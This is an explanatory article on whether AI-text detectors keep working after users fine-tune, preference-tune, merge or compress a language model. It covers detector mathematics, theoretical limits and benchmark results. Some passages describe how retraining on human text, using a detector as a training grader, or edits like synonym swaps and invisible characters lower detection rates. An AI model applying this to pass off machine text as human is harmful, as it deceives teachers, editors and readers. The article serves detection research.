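# Do AI-text detectors still work on language models that users have retrained or modified?

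## How AI-text detectors work and what users can change in a model

An AI-text detector is a program that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Teachers use detectors on essays, journals on submissions, and websites on reviews and comments. Developers build detectors using language models they know. Some train a program to recognise text collected from those models. Others use a model to measure how predictable the words of a text are.

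Suppose someone builds a detector using thousands of answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is an open-weight model from Meta, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it privately and change it. Another person downloads the model, trains it for an evening on ten years of posts from a gardening forum, and starts posting text it generates. The new version exists only on that person's hard drive, so the detector's builder has no samples from it and no way of learning that it exists. Whether the detector still flags the posts depends on what the detector measures and on what the extra training changed.

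### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. The builder gathers human texts, has language models write comparable ones, and labels each text with its origin. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes two common designs. In one, the builder retrains an entire pretrained language model to tell human text from machine text. In the other, the builder leaves the pretrained model unchanged and fits only a linear classifier to the features it computes. Either way, the classifier gives each new text a score, say between 0 and 1, and the detector flags every text that scores above a threshold the builder has picked.

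A detector can learn the wrong distinction if its training examples are poorly chosen. If all the human texts were diaries and all the machine texts were recipes, it could succeed just by telling diaries from recipes. To prevent this, the company behind Pangram, a commercial detector, pairs every human text in its collection with an AI-written one of the same length, tone and topic (Aerts, 2026, *How does Pangram work?*). Training on these pairs produces a kind of map on which texts of similar style lie close together, and the detector judges a new text by where it falls on the map. Longer texts can be placed more precisely, so Pangram sets a minimum length.

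Aerts also says that the method carries over to new model releases, because they inherit much of their predecessors' style. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it concerns official releases. The explanation behind it is worth noting, though. Assistant models have to give clear, helpful answers, training ingrains that preference, and it is then very hard to keep it from surfacing. Our gardener's forum posts work on exactly that preference. Academic opinion of trained classifiers is also less sunny: Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, describe them as excellent within their training domains and unreliable on text from unfamiliar models. (They were promoting a rival method.)

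### Likelihood-based detectors

The rival method, likelihood-based detection, needs few or no labelled examples beyond those used to set a threshold. It uses a language model, called the scoring model, to supply probabilities. The scoring model can be different from the generator, the model that wrote the text.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the scoring model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. Write $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ for the probability of the token that actually stands at position $i$. For a text of $L$ tokens, the average log-probability is

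$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

If a language model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their average log-probability is about −1.04 (using natural logarithms). If an odd word with a probability of 0.01 replaces one of the likelier tokens, the average drops to about −2.02. Language models mostly pick likely tokens, and people choose unlikely ones more often, so the simplest detector flags texts with a high average as AI-written. Many papers use log-perplexity instead, which is the same number with the sign reversed.

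*Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written texts that human experts edited, lists several scores closely related to average log-probability. These include rank (how far down the model's list of likely tokens the actual one stands), log-rank, and entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are, regardless of which token comes next. Bao and colleagues tested these scores on text from five older generators, using each generator to score its own text. On AUROC, a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, average log-probability reached 0.87, log-rank 0.90, and entropy 0.50.

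Raw probability can mislead because the detector doesn't have the prompt, a weakness Hans and colleagues call the capybara problem. They had ChatGPT write a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The result is unsurprising given that prompt, but without it "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are a very unlikely pair, and the scoring model gave the passage a higher surprise score than the average human text. A good detector therefore has to compare the words with what could be expected at that point in the text, and the two best-known methods do this in different ways.

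Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with its alternatives. A sampling model draws other tokens for every position, by default 10,000 of them, while the preceding text stays fixed. The scoring model then supplies log-probabilities for the real passage and for the alternatives. Finally the detector computes

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}},$$

where $\log p(x)$ is the log-probability of the whole passage, $\tilde{\mu}$ is the mean log-probability of the sampled alternatives and $\tilde{\sigma}$ is their standard deviation. In words: how many standard deviations likelier is this passage than a random draw from the model's own predictions? For machine text Bao and colleagues found values around 3, and for human text values near 0. If one model does both the sampling and the scoring, an exact formula replaces the random draws, and the top of the fraction becomes log-probability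 plus entropy. Entropy is useless alone, yet the combination (divided by $\tilde{\sigma}$) lifted AUROC on the five generators from 0.87 to 0.99, which the inventors say they had not foreseen.

Binoculars uses two scoring models with the same vocabulary. Call their probabilities $q$ and $r$. The score is

$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\sum_{v} r(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log q(v \mid x_{<i})},$$

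where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The numerator is how surprising the actual text is to model $q$. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, is how surprising model $r$'s predictions are to model $q$ at the same positions. A strange topic raises both, so it largely cancels out. In the standard version $q$ is Falcon-7B-Instruct and $r$ is Falcon-7B. Falcon-7B is a base model, trained only to continue text, and the Instruct version is the same model after further training to follow requests. Hans and colleagues flag texts that score below 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73, a clear catch. Across several kinds of document, they caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging one human text in 10,000.

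Neither method needs the generator itself, though having it helps. When Bao and colleagues used stand-ins to score text from all five generators, with GPT-J for sampling and GPT-Neo-2.7B for scoring, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.97. GPT-Neo-2.7B was also one of the five generators, so the same test shows the effect of a mismatch between scoring model and generator. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.998 on GPT-Neo's own text and between 0.94 and 0.98 on text from the other four. For DetectGPT, its slower predecessor, the drop was from 0.98 to around 0.85. All five generators were tested as their makers had released them.

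Researchers have since moved to newer scoring models. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on a new detection method, runs both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with pairs from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as well as Falcon. These are still official releases. Closed models are hard to use for scoring because the formulas need the probability of every possible token, and companies that sell access to a model disclose only a few, if any. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing probabilities from the ones the company discloses.

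Hans and colleagues describe their score as a prediction of how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced the text. A retrained model is a test of how far "similar" stretches. (Watermarks, which are patterns that a model's owner plants in its output, sidestep this question but require the owner's cooperation.)

### Measuring how well a detector works

Here are invented results for a detector that someone has tried on 1,000 texts from each of three sources.

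| Source of the texts | Flagged as machine-written | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 950 |
| Original model | 800 | 200 |
| Retrained version | 200 | 800 |

Recall is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, here 80% for the original model and 20% for the retrained version. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, here 5%. At a given threshold, a user's changes to the model can lower recall but don't affect the false-positive rate, because they don't change what people write.

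Accuracy on balanced data combines how often a detector catches machine text with how often it wrongly flags human text. On 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts, the detector is right 1,750 times (87.5%) for the original model and 1,150 times (57.5%) for the retrained version. A detector that flagged nothing would score 50%, so the retrained version's score is only 7.5 points better than no detection.

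Real collections seldom contain equal numbers of human and AI texts. If the original model wrote 500 of 10,000 essays, the detector would catch 400 of them but also wrongly flag 475 of the 9,500 human essays, so most of the essays it flagged would be human-written. If the retrained version wrote the 500 instead, the detector would catch only 100 and still wrongly flag 475.

This is why Hans and colleagues insist on very low false-positive rates. They also cite Liang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. A false-positive rate is always specific to a group of human writers, so a threshold that rarely flags journalists may wrongly flag many students.

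Unlike the figures so far, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text. A value below 0.5 means that human texts tend to get the more machine-like scores. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it can make a detector look better than it is. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, report a case with an AUROC of 0.89 where recall was under 20% at a false-positive rate of 1%. This is possible because AUROC counts all pairs equally, while a 1% limit sets the threshold among the few human texts that look most machine-like. Recall at a stated false-positive rate is therefore the better guide to how a detector will perform in practice.

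### What a user can change

Users have roughly five ways to alter a finished model, and some of them barely touch its prose.

The most thorough change a user can make is to continue pretraining, which means training the model further to predict the next token in a large body of plain text, as its maker did at the start. If people wrote that text, this should make the output much more like human writing. It can also weaken the assistant's style until the model behaves more like a base model, and detectors often classify base models' output as human-written. Continued pretraining generally requires open weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for instance, does not include it among the three training methods it lists.

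Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen texts, usually pairs of a prompt and the desired answer. It raises the probability of the tokens in those answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes far more memory than running the model, so many users use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes each large matrix of parameters $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$, where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. The model then uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Users can share the correction as a small file, called an adapter, which others load on top of the original model.

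How fine-tuning changes a model's style depends on who wrote the answers it is trained on. Human forum posts or novels move the model towards that kind of human writing. Many people instead fine-tune on answers generated by a stronger model, because these are cheap, which should move the model towards the stronger model's style.

Users can also pay to fine-tune some closed models on texts they choose. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, and in 2026 its documentation listed GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among the models customers could fine-tune. These were far from the newest models, but they were good enough to write an essay. According to the trade news site The Decoder, this kind of training is usually used to adapt a model's style.

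Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Microsoft lists DPO as available for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and users can apply it freely to open-weight models. People comparing answers tend to favour tidy, complete, polite ones, so ordinary preference tuning probably makes a model write less like most people. A user can reverse this by marking human texts as preferred and machine texts as rejected.

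Reinforcement fine-tuning, a related method, replaces the pairs with a grader, a program that scores each of the model's attempts. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, lists style as one possible target and o4-mini, a reasoning model, as the only model the method is available for. Training moves the model toward whatever the grader scores highly. Using a detector as the grader would be a deliberate attempt to evade detection, unlike retraining a model to sound like a gardener.

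Merging combines the parameters of two or more models. The simplest method averages the corresponding parameters. Users need the weights of every model they want to merge, and the models must have the same architecture and normally descend from the same starting model. Merging involves no new text, so the merged model's prose will probably fall somewhere between that of the original models, and be more human-like only if one of them already wrote that way.

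Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs. The usual method, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, and is meant to leave the output unchanged. A heavily compressed model may make more mistakes, but there is no reason to expect it to write more like a person. Users can compress a model only if its weights are open.

For detection, open weights and fine-tuning services differ mainly in who holds the modified model. With a service, the customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result through the company's interface. The company could in principle inspect the training data and keep a record of the output, but an independent detector builder has access to neither. With open weights, even the original maker doesn't know what the user has done to the model, but a detector builder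 can download the unmodified parent and use it to generate training examples or as a scoring model.

### How many modified models there are

Most developers who share models do so on the website Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped 1.86 million models there and sorted derivatives, the models that users have modified, by whether they were fine-tuned, quantized, merged or extended with an adapter. IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 146 derivatives.

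The most popular starting point is now Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Hugging Face had more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives at the end of November 2026, on a site with over 3 million public models of all kinds, according to a summary of its autumn report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告*, 2026). Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, listed 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, and put Qwen at 2.6 times Meta's total. That implies about 58,000 for Meta and some 290,000 for the three companies together. New Qwen derivatives were appearing at 180 to 210 a day.

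Other counts differ, it seems mostly because they define a derivative differently. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted about 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gives more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count only derivatives that name their parent model and have more than five downloads, and they exclude copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer. By their count, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026.

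Many of the models in the larger totals should give detectors little trouble. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries who quantize, adapt and repackage other people's models, and a quantized copy writes much like its parent. Some derivatives do not generate text at all. Most derivatives also have few users. Citing Hugging Face's summer figures, the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reports in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, although Hugging Face's March report put that share at only about half.

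In another respect, the public counts are too low, because they include only what people choose to upload. They would omit the gardener's model, which never left the hard drive, and a version of GPT-4o that a customer fine-tuned through Microsoft or OpenAI, which stays on that company's servers.

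## What theory predicts when a model is retrained on human writing

A detector that works on a model can fail on the retrained version for two reasons. Retraining may lower the model's intrinsic detectability, bringing its writing so close to people's that even a new detector trained on the retrained model's output would struggle. Or the writing may still differ from people's, but not in the ways the existing detector measures. This is a failure of transfer, and training the detector on samples from the retrained model would fix it.

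Both can happen at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose every text is one word that completes the sentence "Give the roses some ...". The table gives each word's probability for gardeners in general, for a model as released, and for the same model retrained on forum posts.

| Writer | muck | compost | fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardeners | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Original model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
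| Retrained model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The retrained model has picked up the gardeners' taste for muck and overdoes it, say because a few enthusiasts wrote most of the posts.

### A ceiling on every detector

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two sources of text are. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring sign, between the probabilities that the two sources give each possible text. TV ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when no text could come from both. The TV between the gardeners and the original model is ½(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.3, and the TV between the gardeners and the retrained model is ½(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2.

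Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector whatsoever

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to the same set of texts. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, and recall can't exceed 1. Averaging the resulting limit on recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula.

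At a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. At 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. TV also determines the lowest achievable error rate, which is ½(1 − TV) when there are equal numbers of human and machine texts. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies this standard result to AI detection.

| TV | AUROC, at most | Accuracy on balanced data, at most | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, at most |
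|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 55% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 94.5% | 90% |

A school can catch 90% of machine-written essays while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of writing is at least 0.89.

The AUROC formula gives an upper limit that even the best detector may not reach. With a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.595. The best detector reaches it if, for example, a tenth of the model's texts are of a kind people never write, a tenth of people's texts are of a kind the model never writes, and nothing distinguishes the rest. For other pairs of sources with the same TV, the best detector's AUROC can be as low as ½ + TV/2, or 0.55. In the rose example, retraining reduces intrinsic detectability, lowering the best possible AUROC from 0.67 to 0.61, counting ties as half.

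### Why training on human text shrinks the distance

Fine-tuning makes the training texts more probable, or in other words lowers the model's average surprise at them. If $P$ is the distribution of the training texts and $Q$ is the model's, this average splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

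Training cannot change $H(P)$, the entropy of the training texts. All the improvement therefore comes from reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly $Q$ predicts text drawn from $P$. In the rose example, the divergence of the gardeners from the model falls from 0.21 to 0.09.

Detectors depend on TV rather than KL, and Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}}.$$

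The bound from KL divergence limits total variation distance (TV) to 0.32 for the original model and 0.21 for the retrained one, just above the true values of 0.30 and 0.20. If someone could train a model until its KL divergence from human text was almost zero, TV would also be almost zero, and no detector could do much better than guessing.

Pinsker's inequality guarantees much less for real texts than it seems to, because they are much longer than one word and KL divergence adds up over their tokens, by a chain rule that *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) sets out. For the inequality to guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less on a 500-token post, the divergence for the whole post must be at most 0.02, or 0.00004 per token. At a more ordinary-looking 0.01 per token, it only limits TV to about 1.58, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. A large KL divergence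 doesn't prove that a detector will succeed, either. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) points out that a single text that people sometimes write and the model practically never does can make KL enormous, even if it hardly affects TV.

A retrained model can be hard to tell from one group of human writers and easy to tell from another. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, because schoolchildren in an exam, novelists and scientists working in a second language are different sources. Training reduces the model's divergence from the training texts, but *Stability as a Liability* (2026) notes that it does not directly constrain what the model does outside them. A model trained on forum posts may still write a history essay much as it did before. If it memorises the posts of a few gardeners, further training can also move it away from how gardeners in general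 write.

### Whether more text restores detection

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that a detector can judge many texts from the same source together. A Twitter account, for example, may have hundreds of posts. Unless the model's distribution matches people's exactly, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and AI posts grows towards 1 as posts are added, however small it is for a single post. This assumes that the posts in each collection are independent draws from one source.

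The price is the number of texts. By their derivation, an AUROC of $A$ takes about

$$n = \frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\ln\frac{2}{1-A}$$

independent texts. For an AUROC of 0.95 that is 15 texts at a TV of 0.5 and about 370 at a TV of 0.1. (The derivation assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling. Using the floor of ½ + TV/2 instead raises the numbers to 24 and about 600.) So retraining that cuts TV to a fifth makes the detector's job 25 times as long.

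Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this. A simple classifier that counted words had an AUROC of 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. If scores follow bell curves, combining two independent ones would normally raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something else about the set-up probably helped.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are correlated rather than independent, that a teacher can't ask a student for a stack of essays, and that a person may write or edit some of a bot's posts. The last two objections seem stronger to me in practice, because they concern whether the extra evidence exists.

 

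Correlation between sentences is less damaging to detection. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to texts made up of several independent topics, with related sentences inside each. Detection then needs more sentences, because a sentence that largely repeats the last one adds little evidence. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) let every token depend on all the tokens before it. They prove that a test for deciding which of two known models wrote a text still has error rates that fall exponentially with length, as long as the models' predictions differ by some minimum amount on average throughout the text. The argument therefore doesn't require full independence, but it does require the difference to recur as the text gets longer, and Schnell stresses that length alone can't guarantee this.

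All these results also assume the best possible detector, which compares a text's probability under the human distribution with its probability under the generator's. When someone retrains a model privately, nobody else has the generator's distribution.

### When the scoring model no longer matches the generator

Suppose a likelihood-based detector uses the original model as its scoring model, and the retrained model is the generator. Call the generator's probabilities $g$ and the scoring model's $s$. The average log-probability of the generator's words is

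$$\sum_v g(v)\log s(v) = -H(g) - \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s).$$

The generator picks muck, compost and fertiliser with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it scored its own words, the average would be

$$0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1 = -0.90.$$

The scoring model gives those words probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the average becomes

$$0.6\ln 0.2 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.5 = -1.40.$$

The gap of 0.50 is exactly the KL divergence between the generator and the scoring model. Radvand and colleagues show that the same holds for real text, where a passage's average surprise approaches the generator's average entropy plus this divergence as the passage gets longer.

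The simplest detector treats a low average log-probability as a sign of human writing. Unlikely words lower the average whether a person or a different model chose them. Under the same scoring model, the original model's words average −1.03 and the gardeners' average −1.26, so a threshold of −1.15 separates them. The retrained model's words average −1.40, which is also on the human side of the threshold and even further from it than the gardeners' average.

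On single words, this detector's AUROC drops from 0.67 to 0.39. The best possible value for the retrained model is still 0.61, so most of the drop comes from the detector's failure to transfer to that model. Longer texts make the outdated detector's results worse. Over 100 independent word choices of this kind, a detector matched to the retrained model would have an AUROC above 0.99, while the outdated one would fall below 0.01. Given one machine text and one human text, it would rank the machine text as more human in more than 99% of pairs.

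Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars adjust for how predictable a passage should be, but they also use their scoring models to estimate that. In Binoculars, a word with low probability under the scoring models raises the numerator, while the denominator at that position depends only on the preceding text, so the ratio rises and the passage scores as more human.

A mismatch between the scoring model and the generator does not always hurt detection, which depends on whether the scoring model still assigns lower probability to human text than to the generator's. *DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar theorem, in which a likelihood-based detector's AUROC rises with the divergence of human text from the generator's text, minus the divergence of the scoring model from the generator. The proof assumes normally distributed scores and leaves out the entropy terms, which can matter a great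 deal. For example, a version of our model that wrote "fertiliser" nine times out of ten and split the rest evenly would also differ from the scoring model, but its words would average −0.76, making it easier to catch than the original. Training on varied human writing is more likely to raise entropy than to lower it as in this example.

This helps explain why stand-in scoring models often do well. Bao and colleagues' AUROC fell by only about 0.02 when they used such models. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) reports work in which OPT-125M, a very small model, matched or beat the generator as a scoring model.

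Sometimes, however, the order of human and machine scores does reverse. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o continue Australian legal documents. On these texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.38 and plain log-probability 0.32, both worse than guessing. Their own detector, whose scoring model they had fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers to specialist questions, reached 0.99. It also uses a different formula, so the fine-tuning may not explain all of the improvement. But the texts were the same, so the human and machine writing was distinguishable even where the other two methods failed. GPT-4o was unmodified here, and the unfamiliar subject matter caused the reversal.

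Other researchers try to close the gap directly. *DALD* (2024) fine-tunes the scoring model on fewer than 10,000 samples of the generator's output. *kNNProxy* (2026) leaves the scoring model unchanged and adjusts its predictions using similar passages from a collection of machine text. Both work best with samples from the generator they are meant to detect, and the gardener hasn't supplied any. Mathematical guarantees have the same limitation. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) derives its miss rate for text generated by the model whose probabilities the detector uses.

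### The same failure in trained classifiers

The training examples for a classifier can cause a mismatch similar to the one a scoring model causes in other detectors. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of texts from gardeners and the original model, two-thirds of the texts containing "muck" will have come from gardeners, and about 71% of those containing "fertiliser" will have come from the model. The classifier therefore learns to treat "muck" as a sign of human writing and "fertiliser" as a sign of machine writing. The retrained model uses "muck" more often than either the gardeners or the original model, so the classifier judges its text to be human. Nothing in the training examples could have taught the classifier that too much "muck" is suspicious.

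Real classifiers combine many features, and Radvand and colleagues note that these may be specific to the generators in the training data. Fine-tuning on forum posts might remove the tidy paragraphs and the helpful closing offer but leave some habit of word choice untouched. A classifier that relies on that word choice would still work, while one that relies on the removed features would fail on the same text. The size of the loss depends on what the classifier learned, so there is no formula for it like the one for scoring models. The direction is fairly predictable when the training text is human, because the features that change will mostly move towards the examples labelled human.

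### What the theory leaves open

The total variation (TV) bound limits how well even the best possible detector can perform. It can't be used to work out how close existing detectors come to that limit, or how much a given modification changes the TV between a real model's text and human writing. A few hours of LoRA training on forum posts might cut TV from 0.95 to 0.9 or to 0.3, and the bound gives no basis for predicting which.

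Researchers also can't calculate the total variation (TV) distance directly, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. To estimate it for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Sadasivan and colleagues sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. The estimated distance from human web text was smaller for larger versions of the model. This supports their view that better models are harder to detect, but they compared models of different sizes and didn't test the effect of fine-tuning. Merging words into groups also hides differences that a detector could use.

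In practice, researchers can instead train a new detector on the retrained model's output and compare it with the old one, as they have done with models fine-tuned on human posts and novels. If the new detector succeeds where the old one failed, the problem was that the old one did not transfer to the retrained model. If both fail, the model's text may have become closer to human writing, or the new detector may not be good enough.

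## Benchmark tests on unmodified models that the detector was not trained on

Detectors usually lose some accuracy on models they were not trained on, even if nobody has modified those models. This loss is the baseline for judging the effect of retraining. In benchmark tests, researchers measure it by training a detector on text from some unmodified models and testing it on text from others.

### Early results

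In 2024, detectors appeared to lose much of their ability to identify machine text when tested on new models. Tufts and colleagues tested seven detectors on text from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini and GPT-4o, all new to the detectors. Each model wrote 100 texts for each of seven tasks, from answering questions to writing code, and the texts averaged about 380 to 550 tokens, depending on the task. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Binoculars caught 58% of the machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT 49%. The three trained classifiers caught 3%, 5% and 11%.

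The classifier that reached 11% came from MAGE, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its training data came from ten collections of text, including Yelp reviews, news, Reddit arguments and short stories, so variety was evidently not enough.

Unfamiliar generators were only part of the difficulty. Some of the texts were in Spanish, French or Chinese, and recall depended much more on the task than on the generator. Averaged over the seven detectors, recall for each of the four generators was between 24% and 28% on peer reviews and between 2% and 6% on code.

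### Training on one assistant and testing on others

Newer experiments separate these effects better. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five classifiers on about 18,500 answers from ChatGPT and as many from people. ChatGPT tends to write more than people do, so they matched the answers' lengths to within 20% to keep the classifiers from telling human and machine answers apart by length. They then tested the classifiers on 200 answers from each of five other models: TinyLlama 1.1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B.

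Their best classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa retrained with ChatGPT's answers as its only examples of machine text, had an AUROC of 0.999 on ChatGPT's answers and only slightly less, between 0.976 and 0.993, on those of the five unseen models. A simpler detector, which used only the likelihood of the text under GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, had an AUROC of 0.91 on answers from both ChatGPT and Mistral 7B.

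The classifiers did worse on answers to questions from a second collection, ELI5, named after the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". RoBERTa's AUROC on Qwen2.5 1.5B fell to 0.858. To catch 95% of that model's answers, it would have had to flag 41% of the human ones. Another classifier, which used the language model DeBERTa, had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.61 for each of the five models.

Much of this trouble came from the human texts. Baidya and colleagues also ran the ChatGPT-trained RoBERTa classifier on thousands of ELI5 answers from people and from Mistral 7B. The classifier still recognised the unfamiliar model's text, with an average score above 0.99. But its average score for human text rose from 0.06 to 0.41, and accuracy fell from 97% to 80%. It was mistaking more human answers for machine text, an error that changing the generator cannot cause.

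Baidya and colleagues attribute the drop to a change of domain. That explanation is a little odd, because about 70% of the questions in their first collection came from the same Reddit forum. A difference in formatting between the two collections seems at least as likely to be the cause.

Baidya and colleagues measured how far five models' answers were from ChatGPT's in the internal representation of a DeBERTa model. The two Qwen models were the closest, yet they caused the largest losses for a detector trained on ChatGPT. All six correlations between distance and loss were negative, meaning that closer models tended to cause larger losses, but only one was statistically significant. With five models this is weak evidence, but it fits the theory, in which a move towards human writing does more harm than an equally large move in another direction. How much a user has changed a model may therefore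 be a poor guide to whether a detector still works on it.

A shared brand name is also a poor guide to how well a detector trained on one model will work on another. A simpler classifier that Baidya and colleagues trained on Llama 2 13B had an AUROC of 0.992 on that model and 0.818 on Llama 3.1 8B, also from Meta. Another, trained on Qwen2.5 7B, had an AUROC of 0.941 on a smaller Qwen model.

### What the classifiers pick up

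Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, looked for grammatical reasons why detectors transfer better in some cases than others. They had seven models of 14 to 123 billion parameters write scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. They paired each machine text with a human text on the same topic and prompted the models to match its length. The human abstracts and news articles were at least 1,000 characters long, and the reviews at least 350. Xia and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each combination of model, prompt and kind of text.

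Nearly all the classifiers were close to perfect on the combination they were trained on. Classifiers trained on text from Qwen models or from Solar, a model by the company Upstage, did poorly on text from Llama 3.3 70B. Classifiers transferred more consistently between the other models.

To explain the differences, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features, such as the share of passive verbs. For each feature, they calculated how much the contrast between human and machine text changed from the training data to the test data, and whether bigger changes went with lower accuracy. The best predictor was the past tense for classifiers using DeBERTa, with a correlation of 0.42, and the pronoun "it" for those using RoBERTa, at 0.39. These correlations account for about 17% and 15% of the variation, so no single feature explains most of it, and two classifiers trained on the same texts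 can depend on different features. It would be hard to predict which features will still distinguish machine text after a user retrains the model.

The classifiers also worked without the well-known mannerisms of AI text. Before training, Xia and colleagues had deleted openings such as "Certainly!", along with section titles, bullet points and notes to the user.

One of their prompts partly imitates the effect of fine-tuning on human text by giving the model three human-written examples from the same collection. This was the hardest prompt for classifiers to transfer to or from, with accuracy between 80% and 89%. However, a prompt that gave one human example and asked for the same style made little difference. Fine-tuning typically uses hundreds or thousands of examples and changes the model itself, so neither result shows how much fine-tuning would affect detection.

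As in the other benchmarks, the subject of a text could affect accuracy more than which model wrote it. Accuracy fell as low as 57% when a classifier trained on abstracts was tested on news articles, even though the same model had written both.

### Generators that defeat detectors

The models so far were all instruction-tuned. Shill and Nandi (2026) also included base models in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, and their results vary far more. They ran nine detectors on 720 machine texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, a benchmark Dugan and colleagues released in 2024.

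RAID has eleven generators and two ways of choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which makes the text unusually predictable. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is closer to how people normally use chatbots. Shill and Nandi compared the effect of these 22 combinations with the effect of eleven attacks, which are edits such as swapping in synonyms or inserting invisible characters. The table gives AUROC for five of the nine detectors.

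| Detector | Best generator | Worst generator | Gap | Loss from worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | ChatGPT, 1.000 | MPT, 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.181 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-4, 1.000 | MPT, 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| Average log-probability | GPT-2, 0.978 | MPT, 0.334 | 0.644 | 0.238 |
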